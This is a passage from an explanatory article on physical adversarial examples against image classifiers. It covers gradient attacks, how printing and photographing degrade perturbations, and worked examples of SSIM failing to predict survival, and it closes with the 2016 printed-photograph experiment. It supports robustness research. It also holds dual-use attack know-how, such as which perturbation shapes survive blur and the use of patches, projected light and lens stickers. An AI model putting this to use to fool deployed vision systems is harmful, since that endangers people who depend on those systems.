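# Physical adversarial examples, and whether SSIM predicts which ones survive printing and photographing

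## Adversarial images, printers and cameras: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For vision models, the input is a picture, and the difference between the altered picture and the original is called the perturbation. Papers often describe a perturbation as imperceptible because the two image files score as nearly identical on an automatic measure such as the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares two aligned images window by window on brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they match exactly. However, a model that takes its input from a camera receives a photograph of the printed picture, which the printer, the conditions in the room and the camera have all altered. Researchers compute the score before printing, so it is unclear whether it helps predict if the attack will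 still work on the photograph.

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda, which the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, such as from 120 to 121 on a scale of 0 to 255. GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) reprint the pictures in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* and note that the perturbation in the middle panel is amplified so that readers can see it.

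### How an attack finds its perturbation

Behind the panda is an optimisation problem. In roughly the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ 0\le x_i+\delta_i\le 255\ \text{ for every } i.$$

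Here x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters, which are fixed after training. L is the loss, which rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. The condition on the range 0 to 255 only keeps the result a valid image. When the attacker wants one particular wrong label, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) instead defines the problem as minimising the loss for that label under the same kind of limits.

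The epsilon bound, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. With ε = 8, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. The bound doesn't limit how many pixels change, and the usual attacks change nearly all of them. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and they called more comprehensive notions of it an important direction for future research. So ε is only a rough proxy for what people see. In their tests on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to a quarter of the full range, about 64 steps out of 255. People can still read such digits easily because nearly every pixel in the original images is either full ink or blank, but being able to read a digit doesn't mean failing to notice that someone has tampered with it.

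The cheapest attack takes a single step. For each pixel value the attacker works out whether raising it would raise or lower the loss (the gradient), keeps only the sign of the answer, and moves the value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method and proposed an explanation for why such a small change is enough. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its own weight, the score moves by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of values. The total therefore grows with the size of the picture, even though no value changes by more than ε. A colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, so if one step in one value moves the score by a thousandth of a point, one step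 in all of them moves it by 120 points. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its contributions cancel on average. Whether near-linearity fully explains the effect in deep networks is still open, according to Wiyatno and colleagues, but the linear model is useful for thinking about printing because it shows that many small changes add up only if their signs still match the weights.

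*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the one-step attack is designed for speed, not to find the smallest perturbation that works. Iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used a version that changes each pixel value by 1 per step and clips it to stay within ε of the original. At ε = 8, their rule for the number of steps gives ten. Mądry and colleagues ran a similar attack, projected gradient descent, from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few small test images and found that the final losses were very similar. This is fair evidence that, on those images, further gradient-based search would find little improvement. Kurakin and colleagues describe the perturbations from iterative attacks as finer than those from the one-step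 attack, which is an advantage on a screen but may well be a disadvantage on paper.

All of these recipes need the gradient, and the attacker needs the model's parameters to compute it exactly. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if it assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box tests measure the worst case, but they are also relevant to the other settings because an adversarial example built against one model often fools another. However, white-box access covers only the model. In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, the attackers knew every parameter of the network but did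 not account for the printer or the camera.

Attacks succeed in different ways against classifiers and object detectors. A classifier gives one label to the whole picture, and an attack succeeds when that label is wrong. An object detector draws boxes around the things in a scene and gives each box a label and a confidence. An attack can make it miss a person, mislabel a road sign or report an object where there is none. A detector normally reports only the boxes above some confidence threshold, so an attack's success rate also depends on that threshold.

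### From the file to the model's input

The print-and-camera channel is everything that happens to an image between the digital file and the model's input. The image properties to track through it are fine detail (differences between neighbouring pixels), broad patterns (shapes and shadings many pixels wide) and colour.

The first losses are in colour. A screen mixes red, green and blue light, while a printer lays down inks that absorb light, and printers can reproduce only part of the range of colours that a file can specify. *StegaStamp* (2019), a system for hiding data in printed photographs, takes this limit into account. The printer has to replace an unprintable colour with a printable one, so two different vivid greens in the file can come out the same on paper. Broad shapes survive this step well. So does fine detail that depends on differences in lightness, but detail that depends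 on small differences between saturated hues survives much less well.

A typical laser printer then turns the image into halftone dots, either printing a dot or leaving the paper bare, and the eye blends the dots into a tone. If the printer builds each grey from a cell of 8 by 8 dots, the cell can show 65 levels against 256 in the file, so a change of one or two levels in the file will often disappear. At 600 dots per inch the cell is also 1/75 of an inch wide, so a picture printed at more than 75 pixels per inch loses differences between neighbouring pixels. Real printers arrange their dots more cleverly, but they still trade tone against detail. Over a broad area the average tone and colour come out roughly right. *A binary noisy channel to model errors in printing process* (2011) treats the printing device as a noisy channel for a field of on-or-off dots. To recover the dots, *Halftone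 Image Watermarking by Content Aware Double-sided Embedding Error Diffusion* (2017) scanned its prints at 1200 pixels per inch, then rotated and resized the scans and rounded them to one bit per pixel. A phone photograph of a whole page will rarely capture dots that small.

Paper also changes the image. Ink spreads as the sheet absorbs it, which softens edges and darkens the middle tones. Whites are duller and blacks greyer on paper than on a screen, so printing reduces the contrast of the whole image, including the perturbation. The paper's tint shifts every colour slightly. Printers also differ from one another. James, Gupta and Raviv (2020), in *Printing and Scanning Attack for Image Counter Forensics*, printed the same images on three office machines, scanned them all on one scanner, and found that a network which detected editing traces well on one printer's output did not necessarily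 do so on another's. Their network looked for edited photographs and their experiment involved no camera, so this is only indirect evidence about adversarial attacks, but it does show that the choice of printer changes the fine structure on which some networks rely.

The lighting in a room changes how the printed sheet looks. Uniform lighting alters brightness and contrast across the whole image but leaves detail mostly intact, while a warm lamp adds a colour cast. A shadow adds a new broad pattern on top of the image's own. Glare is worse because it can wipe out detail, pattern and colour wherever it falls.

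The farther the camera is from the print, the fewer camera pixels cover each printed pixel. From far enough away, several printed pixels share one camera pixel and their differences average out, though large shapes and their colours remain visible from much farther away. A tilted view makes the sheet appear as an irregular four-sided shape. *StegaStamp* simulates this by moving each corner of the image at random by up to 10 per cent. Software that can find the corners can warp the picture square again, but it has to interpolate new pixel values, which softens detail and shifts it slightly. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) treats perspective as something that geometric correction removes, but reports that, during training, its image reconstruction was more sensitive to perspective warp than to any other distortion.

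Lens blur probably separates different kinds of perturbation more than any other step. It replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings. If a perturbation adds 8 to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the next, the changes average to nearly zero and the perturbation disappears. If it adds 8 across a region fifty pixels wide, the middle of the region is still 8 higher after the blur. Colours mix at edges but otherwise keep their values. *StegaStamp* simulates poor focus with a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 pixels, and a moving hand with a streak 3 to 7 pixels wide.

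The sensor adds random noise, most visibly in the dark parts of a picture. The noise hides fine detail and makes colours speckled, but it averages out over broad patterns. When Kurakin and colleagues added artificial noise to adversarial images, it undid more of the attacks than changes in brightness or contrast did, although the linear account above implies that such noise should leave a perturbation's total effect unchanged on average.

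The camera's software then fills in the colours that each point of the sensor did not record, sets exposure and white balance, applies a colour correction, and usually smooths away noise and sharpens edges. Smoothing can remove a faint perturbation along with the noise. Exposure and white balance change whole regions together, so broad patterns stay recognisable while their colours shift. The camera also applies a tone curve, which changes the size of a perturbation depending on how bright the area is. *Face morphing detection in the presence of printing/scanning and heterogeneous image sources* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2019) uses such a curve to simulate printing and scanning, mapping a pixel value v to about 15.5·√(v − 20) + 20. Under that curve, a rise of 8 steps in a shadow, from 45 to 53, becomes a rise of about 11.5, while a rise of 8 steps in a highlight, from 237 to 245, becomes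 a rise of about 4.

Most cameras then save the photograph as a JPEG. The format divides the picture into small blocks, stores gradual changes within each block fairly exactly and rapid ones coarsely, and usually keeps colour at a lower resolution than lightness. It therefore loses fine colour detail first and broad patterns last. Finally, software crops the picture out of the photograph and resizes it to the model's input size. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels again, and enlarging cannot restore what earlier steps removed. Cropping and resizing hardly change colour, and they leave broad patterns intact unless a misplaced crop cuts into them.

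Ferrara and colleagues measured the combined effect of real printing and scanning on one face image. They compared the image's frequency spectrum, which separates rapid variation from slow, before and after, and found the fine detail noticeably weaker. The correlation between the two spectra was 0.77. They used a flatbed scanner, with fixed light and no distance or tilt, so a hand-held camera would presumably do more damage.

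### Faint, local and optical changes

The perturbations described so far are faint and cover the whole image, and Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, say this is why cameras capture them poorly. An adversarial patch is instead a visible printed pattern confined to one area, such as a sticker on a road sign, and the attacker may change the pixels inside that area as much as the printer allows. Kurakin and colleagues draw the same contrast between their own work, in which every pixel could change a little, and an earlier attack on face recognition, in which only the pixels on a pair of glasses frames could change, but by a large amount. A patch still has to pass through inks, halftone, paper and lens, but it starts with much more contrast, and its designers can build it from broad shapes rather than fine detail.

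Other attacks don't use a printer. Wei and colleagues describe attackers who project patterns onto faces and signs, point lasers, reflect coloured light off mirrors, or use infrared light that cameras register but people cannot see. Others put translucent dots on the camera lens, so that every photograph has soft smudges. The effect of light on an object still depends on the room and the viewing angle, whereas the effect of a sticker on the lens depends only on the camera and the software behind it. It is unclear which two files a similarity score should compare for these attacks, because no altered image exists until the camera takes one.

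Patches also show why stealth needs its own terms. Wiyatno and colleagues distinguish imperceptible changes from inconspicuous ones, which people may see without finding them suspicious. Both properties depend on human viewers, so establishing either one requires a test with people. A high SSIM describes the similarity of two files. Survival, meaning that the attack still fools the model after being printed and photographed, depends on the particular model, printer and camera. An attack can have any one of these properties without the others.

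### What "SSIM predicts survival" could mean

One would expect adversarial images with higher SSIM to be less likely to survive printing and photographing, because a stronger perturbation lowers SSIM but gives the camera more to pick up. A paper that reports both high SSIM and physical success is in effect claiming that its attack avoids this trade-off.

"Predicts" can still mean several things. The threshold reading is that attacks with an SSIM above some value, say 0.95, fail after printing and those below it survive. The ranking reading is that there is no cut-off, but of any two attacks, the one with the lower SSIM survives more often. The all-else-equal reading is that SSIM tracks survival only when the attack method, pictures, model, printer and camera stay the same and only the strength of the perturbation varies.

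Some invented numbers show how far apart these are. Suppose two attack methods, each at three strengths, happen to produce the same SSIM values.

| ε | SSIM | Survival, method A | Survival, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 20% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.94 | 40% | 5% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 60% | 10% |

In each method's column, survival rises as SSIM falls, so the all-else-equal reading holds. The ranking reading fails, because method B's images at 0.85 have a lower score than method A's at 0.98 but survive half as often. No SSIM threshold works either, because a score of 0.94 goes with 40 per cent survival for one method and 5 per cent for the other.

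Raising ε lowers the SSIM score and strengthens the attack at the same time, so the two move together even if the score carries no information about survival beyond the size of the change. That link disappears when the attack method changes, because two perturbations can have equal SSIM while one consists of pixel-to-pixel variation that the lens averages away and the other of broad shading that it preserves. Changing the printer is a more direct problem for an SSIM threshold, since the outcome may change while the files and their scores stay the same. At best, a threshold could hold for one specific combination of printer, camera and model.

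The readings also require different experiments. Two attacks with the same score but clearly different survival, tested with the same equipment and model, are enough to refute the threshold reading. Testing the ranking reading requires several methods, all tested through the same channel. An experiment that varies only ε can support the all-else-equal reading but can't show how different methods compare.

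## What SSIM measures, with a worked example

Engineers who compress or transmit pictures need to know how much worse the result looks, but asking viewers every time is slow and expensive. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM to predict viewers' judgments of quality automatically. They pointed out that a distortion can be clearly visible without being objectionable. In one example, they stretched the contrast of a photograph of a boat. The difference from the original is easy to see, but the picture scores 0.92, which they consider reasonable because it still looks good. A high SSIM was therefore not meant to show that a change is imperceptible, even on a screen.

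### The formula

SSIM starts from a small window at the same position in both images. Call the pixel values in that window a in the original and b in the altered image. Their means, μ, give the brightness of the window. Their standard deviations, σ, give its contrast, and their covariance, σ with both subscripts, measures how far the two sets of values rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues compare brightness, contrast and structure in turn:

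$$l=\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1},\qquad c=\frac{2\sigma_a\sigma_b+C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2},\qquad s=\frac{\sigma_{ab}+C_3}{\sigma_a\sigma_b+C_3}.$$

The brightness term l equals 1 when the two windows have the same mean, and the contrast term c equals 1 when they have the same standard deviation. The structure term s is essentially the correlation between the two windows. It is 1 if the altered window is light and dark in the same places as the original, and it can be negative if the light and dark places have swapped.

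The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or nearly flat, since the denominators would otherwise approach zero. For pixel values from 0 to 255, C₁ is (0.01 × 255)², or about 6.5, and C₂ is (0.03 × 255)², or about 58.5. Wang and colleagues call the factors 0.01 and 0.03 somewhat arbitrary and report that their results were fairly insensitive to them. Setting C₃ to half of C₂ lets the contrast and structure terms merge, so the product of all three becomes

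$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}.$$

The window then moves across the picture one pixel at a time, and the score for the whole picture is the average over all positions. A drastic change confined to a small area, such as a sticker, may therefore lower the score only a little. An earlier version used an 8 by 8 square in which every pixel counted equally, but its maps of local quality came out blocky. The 2004 version uses an 11 by 11 window with Gaussian weights, which are largest at the centre and fade with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels.

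Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, use a rearrangement of the second factor that makes its behaviour easier to see:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}=1-\frac{\mathrm{var}(b-a)}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}.$$

The numerator on the right is the variance of the perturbation inside the window, and the denominator is the contrast already there plus a constant. If the perturbation is uncorrelated with the picture, none of its other properties affect this factor. The factor is therefore the same whether neighbouring pixels change in the same direction or in opposite directions, even though that determines whether a blurred lens will preserve the change.

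### Two patterns with the same score

Suppose a grey picture has a mean of 128 and a variance of 400 in every 8 by 8 window, so a typical pixel lies about 20 grey levels from the mean. We alter it in two separate ways, with a checkerboard and with stripes. The checkerboard adds 8 to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the next, in both directions. The stripes add 8 to four columns of pixels, subtract 8 from the next four, and so on. Both patterns change every pixel by exactly 8, the most that an epsilon bound of 8 allows. We assume that neither pattern is correlated with the picture.

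Wherever an 8 by 8 window lands, half of its pixels have gone up by 8 and half have gone down by 8. This is true of both patterns, because the stripes repeat every eight columns. The mean therefore stays at 128 and the brightness term is 1. The patterns have a variance of 64, so the variance of the altered window is 400 + 64 = 464, while its covariance with the original is still 400. With equal weights throughout the window, both patterns give

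$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\times 400+58.5}{400+464+58.5}=\frac{858.5}{922.5}\approx 0.93.$$

PSNR doesn't separate them either. The mean squared difference is 64 for both, which gives 30.1 decibels.

Averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels is a crude stand-in for a camera. Every block of the checkerboard contains two pixels raised by 8 and two lowered by 8, so the pattern cancels. If the blocks line up with the edges of the stripes, each block lies inside one stripe and keeps its full change of plus or minus 8. If the blocks were off by one column, the change would average to zero in the half that straddled an edge, but the other half would keep the full 8. The two files have the same SSIM score, but averaging removes the perturbation from the checkerboard file and, when the blocks are aligned, leaves it intact in the striped one.

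When the patterns are moved to a flat area, such as a clear sky, the picture itself has no variance, so the covariance is zero and the score drops to 58.5 / (64 + 58.5), or about 0.48. The score falls this far because there is no texture to mask the change. Averaging still erases the checkerboard and keeps the stripes. The same pattern can therefore score 0.93 on a textured area and 0.48 on a flat one, even though averaging affects it the same way in both.

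A uniform brightening goes the other way. Raising every pixel by 10, from a mean of 128 to a mean of 138, leaves variance and covariance untouched, and the brightness term gives

$$\frac{2\times128\times138+6.5}{128^2+138^2+6.5}\approx 0.997.$$

This change has a larger mean squared difference than either pattern (100 against 64), and averaging leaves it intact, yet its SSIM is almost 1. A real camera might well cancel it by adjusting the exposure. SSIM's brightness term depends on relative change, so the same brightening in a dark area, from 20 to 30, would score only 0.92.

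| Change | SSIM on texture | SSIM on a flat area | Left after 2 by 2 averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, ±8 | 0.93 | 0.48 | nothing |
| Stripes, ±8 | 0.93 | 0.48 | ±8 |
| Brightening from 128 to 138 | 0.997 | 0.997 | +10 |

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a real photograph. They distorted the boat picture in five ways, each with a mean squared difference of about 210. The SSIM score was 0.99 after a brightness shift and 0.92 after a contrast stretch, but only 0.77 after adding black and white dots, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after JPEG compression.

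The standard Gaussian window changes the figures in the table slightly. It gives most weight to the pixels near its centre, so when it sits in the middle of a stripe, part of the change counts as a shift in brightness instead of added contrast. The stripes then average about 0.94 on texture and 0.54 on a flat area, while the checkerboard stays at 0.93 and 0.48. The stripes, which survive the averaging, now score higher than the checkerboard, the opposite of what we would expect if a low SSIM went with survival.

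Processing the images before scoring can matter more. In their tests on compressed photographs, Wang and colleagues averaged the lightness of each picture over 2 by 2 blocks and halved its resolution before computing SSIM. This example uses the same operation to stand in for the camera. The checkerboard would score exactly 1 under their procedure, but it scores 0.93 in software that skips this step. The constants also vary. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) gives them as 0.01 and 0.03, which may be shorthand for the usual factors. If those are the actual constants and pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, the score of both patterns on a flat area would rise from 0.48 to 0.97.

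### Why no threshold can settle survival

Write T for the print-and-camera channel, f for the model and y for the correct label. An attack with perturbation δ on a picture x survives if

$$f\big(T(x+\delta)\big)\neq y.$$

SSIM is a function of x and x + δ alone, so it contains neither f nor T.

Suppose a toy model takes the averaged picture, subtracts the mean of the pixels where the dark stripes would fall from the mean of those where the bright stripes would fall, and gives the wrong label if the difference exceeds 10. On the textured picture, stripes of plus or minus 8 produce a difference of 16 and fool the model, with an SSIM of 0.93. Stripes of plus or minus 4 produce a difference of 8 and fail, with an SSIM of 0.98. If the limit were 4, the weaker stripes would also succeed, and if it were 20, both strengths would fail. The checkerboard fools none of these models at any strength. A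 different model might use only the picture's mean brightness and give the wrong label if that brightness rises by more than 5. The brightening fools this model with an SSIM of 0.997, while the stripes and the checkerboard fail with an SSIM of 0.93.

Making the stripes stronger or weaker can produce almost any SSIM score, and at each score the stripes fool some models but not others. So no SSIM threshold can guarantee survival or rule it out. The only exception is a score of exactly 1, which means the image is unchanged and there is no attack.

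SSIM could still correlate with survival within one family of attacks. On the textured picture, stripes of 4, 8 and 16 steps score 0.98, 0.93 and 0.77, and stronger stripes are more likely to fool the model. Checkerboards of the same strengths would get the same three scores, but none would survive.

### Attacks optimised under an SSIM constraint

Some researchers design attacks by searching for the perturbation that best fools the model while keeping the altered image's SSIM with the original at or above a set minimum, instead of limiting how much each pixel may change.

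Hameed and György did this because pixel distances can be misleading about what a picture looks like. They show a handwritten 3 altered by two attacks. The elastic net attack keeps both the sum of the pixel changes and the sum of their squares small. The other attack starts from its result and improves it under an SSIM constraint. The two images are almost the same Euclidean distance from the original, 2.69 and 2.67, and in both the largest change to any pixel is close to the full range from black to white. However, the elastic net image has an SSIM of 0.39 and the digit is nearly destroyed, whereas the other has an SSIM of 0.58 and is still easy to read as a 3. So SSIM captures something that pixel distance misses. Still, changing pixels from black to white is noticeable. Hameed and György require only that a person can still recognise the digit, which is a much weaker standard than imperceptibility.

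SSIM is awkward to optimise directly, so they set separate lower limits on its two factors, one for brightness and one for contrast and structure combined. Within a suitable region, the images that satisfy each limit form a convex set, which is easier to search. They tested the attack on a digit classifier whose developers had trained it on attacked images to make it harder to fool. Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled this classifier on 7 per cent of the test images, while the SSIM-constrained attacks fooled it on all or nearly all of them. The comparison is uneven because projected gradient descent could change each pixel by at most 0.3 of the full range, a limit that did not apply to the SSIM attacks.

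Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, split the score in the same way. For one image of a handwritten 4, they estimated that the limit on contrast and structure mattered about 145 times as much as the limit on brightness, so they held the mean brightness fixed and constrained only contrast and structure. They report that their method fooled MobileNetV2, a compact network for recognising everyday objects, much more often than comparable attacks with the same average SSIM. This is evidence against using SSIM to rank attacks, since attacks with equal average scores differed in success even before printing.

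An SSIM constraint also affects where the perturbation goes. If SSIM must be at least 0.93 in every window, an uncorrelated pattern can change pixel values by about ±8 steps where the picture's variance is 400, and by about ±16 where it is 1,600. On a flat area the limit is only about ±2. A change of 2 steps may well disappear in the halftone, so whatever survives printing would probably be in the busy parts of the picture. But the constraint doesn't favour stripes over a checkerboard in those parts. Both papers compute the model's loss on the digital image, so their searches favour perturbations that work before printing.

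### Alignment and PASS

All these calculations assume that each pixel in the image under test shows the same point of the scene as the corresponding pixel in the reference image. A small misalignment can lower SSIM more than an attack does. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered pictures within ε = 8 to make a model more or less confident in its answer without changing the answer. The altered pictures had a mean SSIM of 0.892 with the originals. Among harmless changes, saving the picture again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.967, but cropping it by two pixels and resizing it gave only 0.696. A hand-held photograph of a print will usually be misaligned by far more than two pixels.

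Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, proposed a measure that aligns the images before scoring them. They call it the perceptual adversarial similarity score, or PASS:

$$\mathrm{PASS}(x',x)=\mathrm{SSIM}\big(\psi(x'),\,x\big).$$

Here x′ is the altered image and ψ is a homography, a mapping that can shift, rotate, stretch and tilt a flat picture. A search finds the homography that makes the two images correlate best. It first subtracts each image's mean and scales their pixel values to the same overall magnitude, so differences in brightness and contrast don't affect the alignment. The second stage computes ordinary SSIM with the 11 by 11 Gaussian window.

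Rozsa and colleagues designed PASS this way because they were interested in plausibility. A face photographed from a slightly different angle looks noticeably different, but a person checking identities would accept both photos as the same face, and a face-recognition system should too. PASS therefore does not penalize some changes that people can plainly see, so it is more useful for judging whether an image is a fair test of a model than whether anyone would notice the alteration.

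Rozsa and colleagues also define an adversarial image as one that both fools the model and reaches a minimum PASS, which may differ between networks and datasets. In one of their examples, two gradient attacks caused GoogLeNet to classify a picture of a goldfish as "starfish" and "loggerhead turtle", but they recorded both attacks as failures because the PASS values were too low. Anyone comparing PASS with their success rates would find no successful attacks below the threshold, because the definition excludes them.

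A homography is also the right correction for a flat sheet photographed at an angle, so it is a sensible first step before scoring a photograph against a file. It does not correct blur, glare, colour casts or curled paper. The alignment is also used only for scoring, and the model still receives whatever crop its own software produces.

### Four comparisons that papers call SSIM

When an experiment includes photographs, the SSIM in a table of results can refer to any of four pairs of images. The two patterns on a flat area show how much the choice of pair matters. Suppose the averaging is the only effect of printing and photographing, and software then enlarges the averaged picture to its original size by repeating pixels.

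| Images compared | What the score reflects | Checkerboard | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file and altered file | Size of the digital change | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Altered file and its photograph | Fidelity of the channel | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Photograph of the original and photograph of the altered image | What is left of the change after capture | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Simulated print and real print | Accuracy of the simulation | depends on the simulator | depends on the simulator |

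Guo and colleagues compare each original file with its altered version, average the scores over the adversarial images in a test, and take a higher average to mean the changes are harder to see. They count only the images that fooled the model, so the averages for two attacks may come from different pictures. An attack that succeeds only on easy pictures could score better than one that also succeeds on hard ones.

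The SSIM between the altered file and a photograph of its printout measures how well the printer and camera reproduced the file. In the toy case, a high score means the perturbation came through. Real equipment can dull the whites, add a colour cast or soften edges across the whole picture. These changes would probably dominate the score, so a faint perturbation could disappear without affecting it much. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the perturbation fools the model, since it may not have done so before printing.

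A high score has the opposite meaning when SSIM compares a photograph of the original print with a photograph of the altered one. A score of 1 means the camera recorded no difference between the two prints, so the perturbation has been lost. Two photographs never match perfectly, even when they show the same print, because of sensor noise and small camera movements. A fair test would therefore also photograph the unaltered print twice and use the score between those two photographs as the baseline. A score clearly below the baseline would show that some of the perturbation appeared in the photograph, though the model might still label the picture correctly.

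Comparing a simulated print with a real one tests how well the simulation software imitates the printer. A high SSIM score suggests that attacks developed on the simulator face roughly the right distortions, but doesn't prove it. The simulator could reproduce the picture's main shapes and colours well and still get fine patterns wrong, and that error might barely lower a score averaged over the whole picture.

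### Scores at common epsilon bounds

Papers from 2025 and 2026 report SSIM between original and altered files at several bounds. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) released 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, divided equally among three bounds. *VIP* (2025) describes an attack meant to protect visual information from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It reports separate figures for two of these models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and its larger bound is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 steps out of 255. LPIPS, the distance computed from a neural network's features, is lower when images are more alike.

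| Work | ε | Mean SSIM | Mean LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 8 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 16 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 32 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 8 | 0.892 | 0.067 |
| *VIP*, BLIP-2 | 20 | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| *VIP*, InstructBLIP | 20 | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| *VIP*, BLIP-2 | 51 | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| *VIP*, InstructBLIP | 51 | 0.638 | 0.387 |

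Within each work and model, SSIM falls as ε rises, as the formula implies. The decline in the RAID images is close to what the worked example would predict. A pattern that uses the full bound on texture with a variance of 400 scores 0.93, 0.77 and 0.46 at bounds of 8, 16 and 32. Flat areas in real photographs would lower the average, especially at the smaller bounds.

Across papers, though, ε is a poor guide to SSIM. The *VIP* images at ε = 20 score higher than the RAID images at ε = 8. A pattern that used all 20 steps everywhere would score about 0.68 on the texture in the example, so the *VIP* perturbations probably leave most pixels well inside the bound, unless the pictures are unusually busy. *VIP* also tests an attack with no bound. Against BLIP-2, this attack had an SSIM of 0.893, compared with 0.804 at a bound of 51, and it was also stronger, cutting the detection rate to 6.1 per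 cent rather than 12.2 per cent. Against InstructBLIP, the unbounded attack again had the higher SSIM but was slightly weaker, with a detection rate of 10.5 per cent compared with 7.9 per cent. So even among digital attacks from a single paper, the attack with the higher SSIM can be either the stronger or the weaker one.

As a control, Eddoubi and colleagues also added random noise within the same bounds as their attack and measured how much worse each detector became at ranking generated pictures above real ones. The noise reduced performance on this measure by 10 to 16 per cent, and the attack reduced it by 65 to 87 per cent. They don't give SSIM for the noisy images, so we can't tell whether the noisy and attacked images had equal scores. The control does show that changes within the same bounds can reduce performance several times more when they are fitted to the weaknesses of such models.

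They write that "we do not describe the RAID perturbations as imperceptible" and explain that a better SSIM or LPIPS supports a claim of lower measured distortion, not a claim about what people can see. Khanmohammadi and colleagues are similarly cautious about their 0.892. They call the perturbation small but do not claim it is invisible, and they say that a minority of the altered pictures look different on close inspection.

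A low SSIM is also no reason to expect the RAID images to survive printing and photographing. Their SSIM averages 0.47 at ε = 32, which is usually considered heavy distortion. But Eddoubi and colleagues didn't design the perturbations to withstand even ordinary processing such as compression, and they saved the images in a lossless format because such processing could weaken the attack.

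## Printed photographs of faintly altered images: the 2016 experiment

Until 2016, researchers studying adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that an attacker could feed a file directly into the model. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether ordinary attacks would still work if the model received only a phone photograph of a printed picture. They made no effort to help the perturbations survive, so they regarded their results as a lower bound on what a purpose-built attack could achieve. They tested three attack methods at four epsilon bounds with the same printer and phone, so their results show how well the size of a change predicts survival, but they didn't compute SSIM or any other similarity score.

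### The set-up

The model was Inception v3, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. The one-step attack and its iterative version, called the basic iterative method, push the model away from the correct label. The least-likely-class method also works in small steps, but it pushes the model towards the label with the lowest predicted probability for the picture. ImageNet has many similar categories, so an ordinary attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. The least-likely label is usually very different from the correct one, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

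The one-step attack was the weakest on digital files. Across 50,000 images, it roughly halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest bounds, but accuracy fell little further until ε passed 32. The least-likely-class method made the model misclassify most images at small bounds. Kurakin and colleagues printed only images with ε of 16 or less, because they thought people would perceive changes that small as slight noise, if at all. They did not test this on viewers.

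The researchers put pairs of original and altered pictures on pages with QR codes in the corners, printed the pages on a Ricoh office printer at 600 dots per inch, and photographed them with a hand-held Nexus 5X phone. Software found the codes, warped the photographed page into a rectangle and cut out each picture. If the software couldn't find a corner, they discarded the whole photograph, which typically removed 3 to 6 per cent of the images.

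They deliberately left lighting, distance and angle uncontrolled, since small variations might destroy a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. Still, they took every photograph in normal indoor light with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that changing the camera's distance severely disrupts most attacks, so the 2016 results don't carry over to a sign seen from a moving car, or to any object seen from many angles.

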